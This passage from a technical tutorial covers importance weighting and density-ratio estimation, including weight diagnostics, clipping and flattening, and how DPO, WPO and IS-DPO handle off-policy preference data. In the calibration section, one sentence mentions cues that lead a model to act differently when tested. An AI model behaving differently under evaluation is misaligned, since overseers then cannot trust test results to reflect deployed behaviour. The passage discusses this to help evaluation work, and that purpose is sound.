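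Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared gap under Q between a model g(x) and the true ratio w(x). Expanding the square gives

½E_Q[(g − w)²] = ½E_Q[g²] − E_Q[g w] + constant.

The middle term contains the unknown w, but E_Q[g w] equals E_P[g], which the developer can estimate by averaging g over the target samples. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also describes a version that builds g as a weighted sum of fixed functions and has an exact formula for the coefficients. This version then sets any negative coefficients to zero.

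### The density chasm

A classifier can classify almost every sample correctly and still give a poor estimate of the ratio. Rhodes and colleagues call this the density chasm. In their simplest example, P and Q are normal distributions, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had the correct form and only one parameter to fit, but its estimate from 10,000 samples was far off.

This happens because the training loss barely distinguishes between very large ratios. A target point with an estimated ratio r adds log(1 + 1/r) to the loss, which is about 10⁻⁶ if r is a million and 10⁻¹² if r is a trillion. Both are practically zero, even though the ratios differ by a factor of a million. In the experiment, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

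Rhodes and colleagues found that the trouble typically starts when KL(P‖Q) exceeds about 20. Two language models reach that level over a 200-token response if their divergence averages 0.1 per token. The trouble can also occur below 20, as in the simple example, where the divergence is only about 13.

Sometimes the classifier separates the samples by something irrelevant. If every logged request mentions the product's old name and every new request mentions the new name, the classifier will be nearly perfect and the weights will be useless. The developer should remove features like this if they don't affect the outcome.

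For samples that really are far apart, Rhodes and colleagues proposed telescoping. They build a chain of intermediate distributions p₁, p₂, … between P and Q, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results:

P/Q = (P/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_{m−1}/Q).

Each classifier now has a hard task, so its errors are informative. For continuous data, each intermediate sample is a weighted blend of a point from P and a point from Q. For discrete data, it takes some parts from the P point and the rest from the Q point. The researchers accurately estimated average log-ratios above 30 with this method. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead addresses the problem with multinomial logistic regression, which separates several distributions at once.

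Telescoping requires the developer to choose the number and spacing of the steps, and each step adds error to the product. The developer also applies every classifier to the same x, although each was trained near a different pair of distributions. With text, combining parts of two responses produces passages that neither model would write. Even with a perfect ratio, a weighted average at a divergence of 20 would need about e²⁰, or roughly 500 million, logged points under the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis.

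### Ratios without an upper limit

The theory behind KLIEP assumes that the density ratio has a maximum, which is false even for two normal distributions with equal variances and different means. The ratio between two language models does have a maximum, but it is so large that theory for unbounded ratios is often more useful.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) proves that neural networks trained with the least-squares or logistic loss can learn unbounded ratios at close to the best possible rate. The main condition is that large weights become exponentially rare under Q, and the two shifted normal distributions do not meet it. The paper also finds that a flexible predictor trained on the old data without weights can do nearly as well on the target as one trained with them. In some simulations it did better than weighted training with the true ratio. Unweighted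 training does not help a developer who needs an average, because the plain average of the pilot's logs is still far too low.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) weakens the condition on large weights. Its method first estimates the ratio of P to a mixture of P and Q. With an equal mixture, this relative ratio cannot exceed 2. The method then caps the estimate and converts it back into P/Q. The guarantee requires some power of the weight higher than the second to have a finite average, which is true for the shifted normal distributions. It also requires the relative ratio to satisfy a smoothness condition.

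The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. A weight of 20 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.905, but an estimate of 1.95 converts to 39, so an error of about 2% nearly doubles the weight.

### Extrapolation, calibration and missing features

Both results assume that Q has positive probability wherever P does. Where it doesn't, the methods still return a number. Chen and colleagues point out that least-squares fitting stays well defined there but returns an extrapolation that depends on the form of the model, not on data.

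KLIEP can also hide the missing requests, because it forces the average weight to 1. In the restricted pilot, the average of 0.8 was the only sign that requests were missing. If each category has its own adjustable weight, KLIEP gives the same result as self-normalisation, 0.025. The classifier method keeps the average of 0.8 if the developer doesn't normalise its weights.

A classifier can also rank every request correctly and still give bad weights. Suppose it is trained on equal numbers of requests from P and Q and is overconfident, with all its log-odds twice what they should be. Its ranking is unchanged, and so is any score based on ranking, but every weight is squared. The weight for hazardous requests becomes 400 instead of 20. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration separately before treating a classifier's score as a ratio.

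The choice of features matters as much as the classifier. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* that the ratio computed from features equals the true ratio if the features keep enough information to reconstruct x, but few practical features keep that much. If the developer records only whether a request is routine, then sensitive and hazardous requests both get a weight of 0.50/0.10 = 5, and the estimated harm rate is 0.053, less than half the true rate of 0.12.

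The same paper describes a circular problem that held back importance weighting in deep learning. Raw images were too complex for the existing ratio estimators, so researchers wanted to use the features inside a trained classifier. But training that classifier properly required the weights. Features from unweighted training reflected the old data and helped only slightly. Fang and colleagues alternated between the two tasks, recalculating the weights for each small batch of data and then updating the classifier. General-purpose pretrained models now provide features without requiring the weights first, but those features can still omit relevant information.

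### Checking the weights

The table shows how three of these errors affect an expected log of 1,000 requests. All the harm rates are self-normalised, and the true rate is 0.12.

| Weights | Estimated harm rate | Average weight | Hazardous share after weighting | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 190 |
| From an overconfident classifier | 0.39 | 5.3 | 0.76 | 17 |
| Sensitive and hazardous requests merged | 0.053 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 360 |
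| From KLIEP, no hazardous requests in the logs | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0 | 502 |

The average weight, computed on logs not used for fitting, should be close to 1. With 1,000 requests and correct weights, its standard error is about 0.065, so an average of 5.3 clearly fails. The last two rows pass this test, and their effective sample sizes are larger than that of the correct weights.

A balance check exposes both problems. The developer compares the weighted average of a feature in the logs with its unweighted average in the target sample. Here the weighted share of hazardous requests is 0.05 or zero, but the target share is 0.20. The check must use features that were not used to fit the weights. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights to make the averages of the fitted features agree, so agreement on those features is little evidence that the others agree.

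A calibration curve tests the classifier itself. The developer groups held-out samples by their predicted c(x) and measures what fraction of each group came from the target. The overconfident classifier gives hazardous requests a probability of 99.8%, but only about 95% of them come from the target. The curve is least precise where the weights are largest. With equal sample sizes, weights of 100 and 1,000 correspond to probabilities of 99.0% and 99.9%, and distinguishing them takes hundreds of held-out samples with scores in that range.

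A calibration check cannot detect the merged categories, because the classifier's probabilities are correct for the features it has. Only a balance check on the omitted feature will detect the error, and that is possible only if someone recorded the feature. For instance, a developer who compares test prompts with real ones may have no record of the cues that lead a model to act differently when tested.

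## Measuring and limiting the variance of the weights

Correct weights can still give a useless estimate if a few data points carry nearly all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy. With language models, the usual cause is long text, because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio.

### Growth with length

Suppose that at every step the old model chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, while the new model gives the first one 0.55. The ratio is 1.1 for the first token and 0.9 for the second, so its second moment under the old model is 0.5 × 1.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 1.01. If the steps are independent, the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. For a response of T tokens with ratios r₁, …, r_T,

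E_Q[w²] = E_Q[r₁²] · … · E_Q[r_T²] = 1.01^T.

| Tokens | Second moment of the weight | n/(1 + χ²) for 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 145 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.5 |
| 2,500 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0000002 |

Chen and colleagues give the same formula for any process with independent, identically distributed ratios. Real tokens depend on the ones before them, but the second moment still can't fall as the response gets longer. Whatever the text so far, the next token's ratio averages 1 under the old model, so its average square is at least 1. If the average square is at least 1.01 after every possible beginning, the second moment after T tokens is at least 1.01^T. Growth is slower where both models give nearly all the probability to the same next token, as they often do in the middle of a word. Some training methods weight each token separately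 to avoid the product, but this changes what they estimate.

### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, roughly exp(KL(P‖Q)) draws, can require a far smaller sample than the second moment does. In the two-token example, KL is 0.005 per token, or 5 after 1,000 tokens, so the rule requires about 150 (e⁵) draws, compared with a second moment of 21,000.

Their theorem is more cautious than the rule. If n = exp(KL + t), the expected absolute error is at most

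‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_P(log w > KL + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under P. The second term stays large until t exceeds the usual spread of log w. In the other direction, if n = exp(KL − t) with t well above that spread, the average weight will probably fall far short of 1. Between these two sizes the theorem settles nothing. After 1,000 tokens the spread is about 3.2, and e^3.2 is about 25, so a requirement of 150 could easily be 6 or 4,000.

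*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The estimate converges to the right value if and only if w(Y)/n shrinks to zero, where Y is a draw from the target. In practice, the sample size n has to be much larger than the weight of nearly every response the new model would write. A sample of 150 is too small, because about half of the new model's responses have weights above 150.

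*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ² but can be arbitrarily far below it, and that the KL divergence can be finite when the variance is infinite. The paper also derives from the theorem an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives necessary sample sizes from several distances between P and Q, and finds that KL and χ² give sharper requirements than total variation or Hellinger distance, which treat P and Q symmetrically.

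### An error bar that is too small

At 2,500 tokens, the log-weight in the example is a sum of 2,500 small terms, so it is approximately normal and the weight itself is approximately log-normal. The log-weight has a standard deviation of 5 under both models, with a mean of −12.5 under the old model and +12.5 under the new one. The mean under the new model is the KL divergence in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and exp(12.5) is about 270,000.

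Suppose the developer has 1,000 old responses. The largest weight among them will typically be about 33. Its logarithm, 3.5, is 1.8 standard deviations below the new model's average, so about 96% of the new model's probability lies on responses with larger weights than any of the 1,000. Even with 270,000 responses, about two thirds of the probability would typically lie on responses with weights above the largest one sampled. Reducing this to 5% would take tens of billions of responses. The rule greatly underestimates the number of responses needed here because it assumes that log w varies little, and a spread of 5 is not small next to a mean of 12.5.

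Suppose f equals 1 everywhere, so the right answer is 1. In a typical sample of 1,000, with each ranked draw at its median value, the estimate is 0.056. Its estimated standard error is 0.034, but the true standard error is about 8,500.

Both numbers fail because they depend on very rare responses, and the variance depends on even rarer ones. Most of the average weight comes from responses whose log-weight is around five standard deviations above its mean under the old model, which occur about once in 3.5 million draws. Most of the variance comes from responses around ten standard deviations above, which have weights near 10¹⁶ and occur about once in 10²³ draws. A sample too small to estimate the mean is therefore far too small to estimate the variance.

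The estimates also tend to be too low, because when the average depends on a few enormous weights, most samples contain none of them. Underestimating is dangerous if f measures harm. Kimura and Hino mention experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates of a classifier's error were consistently too low.

### What each diagnostic detects

The table compares this log-normal sample with an example that Chatterjee and Diaconis constructed to make their own diagnostic fail. In their example, Q is uniform over many items (a million in this comparison), while P puts just over half its probability on one item and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That item's weight is about 500,000, and every other weight is 0.5. A sample of 1,000 from Q has a 99.9% chance of missing that item.

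| | Log-normal weights | One heavy item, missed |
|---|---|---|
| True average weight | 1 | 1 |
| Average weight in the sample | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| Estimated standard error | 0.034 | 0 |
| ESS | 2.8 | 1,000 |
| Largest share of total weight | 57% | 0.1% |
| Pareto-k | about 2 | no tail to fit |

Every diagnostic except the standard error gives a clear warning about the log-normal sample. Only the average weight does so for the other one.

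The ESS measures how uneven the observed weights are. Elvira and colleagues object that it always lies between 1 and n, although the true effective sample size can be zero when the variance is infinite and can exceed n when Q is better than P for the question asked. In their test with two normal distributions of equal variance, the ESS overstated the true figure at every distance between the means. When Q was wider than P, it was sometimes too low, so a low ESS doesn't prove that an estimate is poor. An analyst can also easily inflate the ESS by drawing a new sample from the weighted points in proportion to their weights. The new points all count equally, so the ESS returns to n even if they are copies of a single response.

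Elvira and colleagues suggest replacing each weight w in the formula with |f|w. For the three kinds of request, this lowers the ESS of 1,000 logged requests from 190 to about 7. The inverse square root of 7 is 0.38, and multiplying it by 0.12 gives the same standard error as before, 0.045. So the estimate is about as precise as a count of seven harmful events, which is much easier to interpret than an ESS of 190. The new ESS still can't account for harmful events that are missing from the log.

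Checking that the average weight is close to 1 has theoretical support. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that importance sampling fails when the sample is too small, and the worst-case function in their proof was the constant 1, whose weighted average is the average weight. However, the check requires a fully known ratio. As with missing categories, it also has to come before self-normalisation and can overlook a small gap.

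Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed testing for convergence by dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averaging this share over repeated samples, and comparing the average with a threshold such as 0.01. They proved that the share must be small if the estimate has converged, but their example shows that a small share doesn't guarantee convergence. A developer with a single log has only one noisy value of the share instead of an average. In the three-request example, the share is 20/1,000, or 2%, so the developer would need more than 2,000 requests to get below a threshold of 1%.

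Pareto-k describes how quickly the largest weights thin out. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of another distribution, to the largest weights. From S draws they use the top 0.2S or 3√S, whichever is smaller, which is 94 out of 1,000. The fitted shape k shows how heavy the tail is. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean is finite if k is below 1. Their rule of thumb for the smallest adequate sample is 10^(1/(1−k)):

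| k | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion |

They recommend a warning when k exceeds 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) or 0.7, whichever is lower, where S is the number of draws. This threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, instead of the usual four times. *Pareto diagnostics*, a guide from the statistical software project Stan, lists functions that return k, the threshold and the minimum sample size.

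The statistic is well suited to language models because it reflects the sample actually drawn. The log-normal distribution has finite variance and a theoretical k of zero, but the 94 largest weights out of 1,000 look like a tail with k around 2. Vehtari and colleagues show the same effect with bounded ratios. They drew 10,000 points from a heavy-tailed distribution to estimate properties of a normal one. By 128 dimensions, only a few points had weights noticeably above zero, and the estimated k was high enough to indicate a problem even though the variance was finite.

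Pareto-k cannot detect a heavy tail when the large weights are missing from the sample. Vehtari and colleagues call such cases artificial and, except in very small samples, report none in their simulations and applications. This is less reassuring for alignment work. If training gives a new model a behaviour that the old one almost never showed, the weights look much like the second column of the table, with one rare, enormous value and the rest ordinary.

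### Remedies and the bias they add

Every method of shrinking the largest weights lowers the variance by slightly changing the quantity being estimated, and the change is greatest where P and Q differ most. The table shows the results of applying the common methods to 1,000 logged requests with a true harm rate of 0.12. Total error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and standard error.

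| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error | Total error | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified weights | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 190 |
| Self-normalised | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 190 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.076 | 473 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.079 | 774 |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.061 | 486 |
| 100 of the 1,000 requests drawn from P | 0.120 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 403 |

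Clipping replaces w with min(w, c). For a non-negative f it lowers the expected estimate by

E_Q[max(w − c, 0) · f].

A cap of 5 changes only the weights of hazardous requests. Their contribution to the total weight drops from 0.20 to 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and half of them end in harm, so the bias is −0.15 × 0.5 = −0.075. The developer would report 0.045 with a standard error of 0.013. This estimate is more than five standard errors below the true value, but it would look more reliable than the uncapped one because its standard error is smaller and its ESS is 473 rather than 190.

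If f is between 0 and 1, the bias from clipping can't exceed the weight removed, here 0.15, so the true rate lies between 0.045 and 0.195. This range holds for expected values, so the developer still has to widen it at both ends to allow for sampling error. It also doesn't account for weight that is missing from the log altogether.

Clipping helps when data are scarce. A fixed cap adds the same bias at any sample size, but it removes the most variance in small samples. In this example, a cap of 5 lowers the total error if the log has fewer than about 330 requests. The cap should therefore rise with the sample size. A rule by Ionides, which Vehtari and colleagues describe, sets it at √n times the average weight. For 100 requests the cap is about 10, and for 1,000 it is about 32, which clips no weights.

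Pareto smoothing is a gentler form of clipping. It replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted tail, capped at the largest raw weight. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, it nearly always had a lower error than clipping. Its error bars remained usable up to a k of about 0.7, while those for clipping started to fail at 0.5 because clipping biases the estimate.

Self-normalisation adds the least bias, and that bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it doesn't fix degeneracy. For the log-normal sample, it would change the average weight from 0.056 to exactly 1, but one response would still have 57% of the total weight.

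Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed, replaces each weight w with w^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 ignores the weights, and setting it to 1 keeps them unchanged. Since the new weights no longer average 1, the developer then self-normalises. The resulting estimate is for a population between P and Q, with probabilities proportional to P^λ · Q^(1−λ). With λ = 0.5, this population has 76% routine requests, 19% sensitive and 5% hazardous. The harm rate of 0.042 is correct for that mix, but not for the target population P. With long responses, flattening can make the estimate far more stable. In the log-normal example, λ = 0.5 reduces the second moment, after rescaling the weights to average 1, from 7 × 10¹⁰ to about 520. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) uses a related exponential smoothing to train policies from logs. It combines the smoothing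 with pessimism, meaning that the training objective allows for the uncertainty of the estimates, and proves bounds on the result.

Relative weights compare P with a mixture of the two distributions:

P(x) / ((1 − λ)Q(x) + λP(x)) = w / (1 − λ + λw).

Relative importance weights can't exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the weight of a hazardous request falls from 20 to 6.9. Kimura and Hino, who credit the method to Yamada and colleagues, consider it more stable to compute than flattening, because flattening still requires the full ratio. The bias again remains however much data the developer collects, and someone has to choose λ.

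The same relative weights are unbiased for data that really come from the mixture. If the developer pools 100 requests from the post-release population with 900 from the pilot, the standard error is 0.026, compared with 0.032 for the 100 new requests alone. This result requires using the mixture probability as the denominator for every request, including the new ones. Dividing each request's target probability by its probability under its own source is also unbiased, but the standard error is then 0.043 because pilot requests keep their weights of 20. Elvira and colleagues report that the mixture denominator always does at least as well for the plain estimator. The same applies to a developer who pools responses from several earlier versions of a model.

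A second source that doesn't match P can concentrate on the cases that matter most. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit this idea to Hesterberg, who suggested a mixture with one component aimed at the region where f is large. They also warn about adaptive methods that tune the mixture to minimise the estimated variance, because that estimate can be badly wrong. The same warning applies to a developer who tries several caps and keeps the one with the smallest error bar.

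### A bound for learning from weighted data

So far the developer has estimated one number. Training a model on weighted data is harder, because the training procedure looks through many candidates and favours those with low weighted loss, including any whose loss is low by luck. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved limits on how far the weighted loss can mislead. For a single fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and n data points, the true loss under P is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

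weighted loss + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 d₂ log(1/δ)/n),

where M is the largest possible weight and d₂ is the second moment. To choose among K candidates, one replaces log(1/δ) with log K + log(1/δ).

For the three kinds of request, M = 20 and d₂ = 5.28. With 1,000 requests and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.04 and 0.18, so an estimate of 0.12 has an upper limit of 0.34. With 1,000 candidates, the limit rises to about 0.57. These limits are loose, but they don't fail silently, provided that M and d₂ come from knowledge of P and Q and not from the sample. For the log of 100 requests that happened to contain no hazardous ones, the bound adds 0.96 to the estimate of 0.02. The resulting limit of 0.98 shows correctly that the log rules out almost nothing.

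The bound becomes useless for long responses. In the two-token example, M is 1.1^1000, or about 10⁴¹. Cortes and colleagues have another bound that requires only that the weights have a finite second moment, but its error shrinks as 1/n^(3/8) instead of 1/n^(1/2), so halving the error takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times. They also prove that some dependence on the second moment is unavoidable.

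Cortes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on points from two normal clusters and tested them on points from two others. Weighted training worked when the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the test clusters. When they were 0.3 times as wide, which makes the second moment of the weights infinite, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. In a related calculation, with Q a tenth as wide as P, the largest weight grows roughly as n^0.99, almost in proportion to the sample size n, so collecting more data hardly reduces its influence. Cortes and colleagues add that capping the weights doesn't always help.

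### What to state with a weighted estimate

Readers can't reconstruct most of these checks from an estimate and its error bar. A developer who publishes a weighted estimate should also give the following, shown here with values from the 1,000 logged requests where they apply:

- What P and Q are, when the data were collected, and which kinds of case the access rules or filters kept out.
- How the developer obtained the ratio. For language models this includes the temperature and any cut-off, and for an estimated ratio the results of calibration and balance checks.
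- The number of data points, the typical length of the responses, and how many points show the outcome in question (about 18 harmful ones).
- The estimate from unmodified weights, next to any modified version, with the cap or λ and whether the developer chose it before seeing the results.
- The average unmodified weight and its standard error (1.0 and 0.065).
- The share of weight that clipping removed and the range this implies (0.15, and 0.045 to 0.195).
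- The ESS, the version that includes f, and the largest share (190, 7 and 2%). For weights that vary continuously, Pareto-k and its threshold belong here too.
- A description of the heaviest points. Here ten hazardous requests carry 20% of the weight and 83% of the estimated harm, so it is worth reading all ten.
- The result of any direct test on fresh data from P, even a small one, since that is the only figure in this list that doesn't depend on the weights or on the old data.

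## Learning from preference data collected under another model

In preference training, P is the distribution of responses from the model being trained, and Q is the distribution from the earlier or unrelated model that wrote the compared responses. Importance weights could in principle correct for the difference. Most preference training omits them, and some methods described as importance weighting compute something else.

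### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the usual reinforcement-learning objective, average reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

1. A known formula gives the model that maximises this objective: π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.
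2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which is impractical to compute, cancels.
4. Training puts the current model π in place of π* and makes the raters' choices as likely as possible.

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

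−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, the log-ratios differ by log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the model then predicts that a rater would choose y_w 53% of the time. For a prediction of 88%, the log-ratios would have to differ by 20. A small β therefore lets the model move far from the reference.

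### The log-ratio and the pair weight

In this loss, the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref serves as the reward. The ratio is easy to mistake for an importance weight, but an importance weight would multiply the whole loss for a pair, according to how likely the current model is to write those two responses. Plain DPO has no such weight, so every pair counts equally.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the correct weight, which they use to retrain a reward model. If an old model π_old wrote both responses, the probability of a recorded comparison is

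P(x) · π_old(y_w|x) · π_old(y_l|x) · P(rater prefers y_w | x, y_w, y_l).

With the current model as the writer, π replaces π_old and the other two factors stay the same, provided that the prompts and the raters' standards have not changed. Dividing gives

w = (π(y_w|x)/π_old(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x)/π_old(y_l|x)).

When π_old is also the reference model, the reward and the weight depend on the same two ratios, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected response. If the logarithms of these ratios are a and b, the difference in reward is β(a − b) and the logarithm of the weight is a + b. If training doubles the probability of both responses, the reward difference is zero and the weight is 4. If it doubles one and halves the other, the weight is 1.

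The weight would not matter for a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data on every possible pair, because the expected loss for each pair is lowest at the true preference probability, whatever the pair's weight. A real model fits some pairs at the expense of others, and the weights determine which errors count most.

Pair weights are also very noisy. For a given prompt, the second moment of the pair weight is the square of the second moment for one response. In the earlier two-token example, the second moment was 145 for a 500-token response, so it is about 21,000 for a pair of them.

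### Weighted Preference Optimization

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces Weighted Preference Optimization, which weights each recorded pair of responses by the product of their probabilities under the current model, π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x). The weight comes from a thought experiment in which the current model writes two responses to a prompt from the dataset, and the pair is kept only if the dataset contains it. Over many repetitions, each recorded pair appears in proportion to this product. Training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by making the recorded responses improbable.

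Ackermann and colleagues object that the formula leaves out the denominator, π_old. This omission is harmless only if π_old is uniform, giving every possible response the same probability. Otherwise the old model's probabilities influence the result twice, because they have already determined how many responses of each kind the dataset contains.

Suppose a model gives formal answers 90% of the time and informal answers 10% of the time, with the same number of wordings for each, and the developer starts training it on its own responses. P and Q are then identical, so every weight should be 1. Weighting individual responses by π alone would instead raise the share of formal answers from 90% to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%.

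In practice WPO's weights are much milder. A long response has a tiny probability (200 tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰), so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For 100-token answers, this shrinks the ninefold difference between formal and informal answers to about 2%. They then divide each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is the average probability of a token that the model samples. This prevents a prompt from losing weight just because it has many plausible answers. The resulting weights mildly favor text that the current model is likely to write, but they do not estimate P/Q.

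Even so, WPO helped in the paper's tests, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models. After a correction for response length, the model beat GPT-4-turbo in 20.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark when trained with DPO and 24.4% when trained with WPO. Without dividing by the average token probability, WPO reached 22.0%, so well over half of the gain came from that step. Weighting by the rejected response alone did about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than DPO. Correcting for which model wrote the data should require both factors, which suggests that WPO works at least partly for another reason.

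Ackermann and colleagues compared the two methods in six settings. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and measured how often it scored the trained model's response above the dataset's reference response.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | +3.3 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | +1.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | −0.3 |
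| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | +1.2 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | −1.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | −3.1 |

They describe this as a consistent improvement, but WPO did better in three comparisons and worse in three, and the average difference is 0.1 points. Only the first row is an average over several training runs. The missing denominator is also hard to avoid, because a developer using UltraFeedback usually cannot compute the probability that GPT-4 gave to its own response. Ackermann and colleagues accept that assuming a uniform model may be reasonable in that case.

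### Responses that nobody compared

A pair weight can only change the influence of responses in the data. Suppose raters have compared responses a and b to a prompt and mostly prefer a. Nobody has seen response c, which the reference model writes one time in a billion. The table shows two models that training might produce, with β = 0.1.

| | Reference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a (preferred) | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.0066 |
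| Probability of b (rejected) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0033 |
| Probability of c (never compared) | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Correct pair weight | 1 | 0.87 | 0.00009 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Second moment of π/π_ref | 1 | 100,000 | 980 million |

Both models make a twice as likely as b, so they have the same DPO loss, even though Model 2 almost always writes c. If c is harmful, the training loss does not reflect that.

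*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. It calls coverage global if π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below a fixed limit for every model that training could produce, and shows that DPO cannot guarantee a good result without it. In the example, the limit would have to be a billion. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs only local coverage, a limit on the ratio for models within a certain KL distance of the reference. It computes the KL penalty on the model's own responses, so the penalty rises if the model starts writing c. At β = 0.1, the penalty for Model 2 is about 2 points of reward. This penalty does not protect completely against c, because a reward model trained without examples of c could overrate it by more than that.

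DPO can move towards c even though c appears nowhere in the loss. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) explains this by splitting each update into a push up on the preferred response and a push down on the rejected one. In DPO the two pushes have equal strength. Two responses to the same prompt usually have much in common, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. If ρ is the cosine similarity between the gradients of their log-probabilities, the preferred response becomes less likely whenever its gradient is shorter than ρ times the rejected response's gradient. When both responses lose probability, it must go to other responses, which can include c.

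An importance weight multiplies both pushes by the same number, so it cannot change this outcome for a given pair. Song and colleagues point out that the drift can help when all the recorded responses are poor, because the model may generalise to better ones that nobody compared. Without such generalisation, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of bad ones.

Coverage may not fully explain DPO's weaknesses. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, methods that used fresh samples outperformed offline ones, but neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap.

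### Weights against over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a model gets worse as training continues, even though the training objective keeps improving. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) traces this partly to the way DPO limits drift from the reference model. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately a constant, plus a term that rewards a larger difference in log-ratios, plus a term that penalises the square of that difference. If the current model wrote the pairs, the squared term would have the same effect on the update as a KL penalty. With old pairs, it has that effect only while the model is close to the reference.

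The proposed remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss by the product of the two ratios and caps that product. If the two models have the same support, the uncapped loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs. The paper's formula uses a maximum for the cap, which would create a floor instead, so implementations should follow the text and use a minimum.

The IS-DPO experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, most other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. The best cap on the importance weights was about 2.7, so the weights could raise a pair's influence only a little but could reduce it to almost nothing.

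IS-DPO's success probably did not come from estimating the loss on fresh pairs. Training settled at a KL divergence of about 30 from the reference. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, estimating an average over the new model's responses at that distance would take around e³⁰, or 10¹³, old responses. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratios shrank during training, so fewer and fewer pairs influenced the model, and they compare the effect to early stopping. For example, Model 2 in the table has most of its probability on c, so the pair of a and b has a weight of 0.00009 and training on it practically stops. This prevents further drift but does not move any probability back from c.

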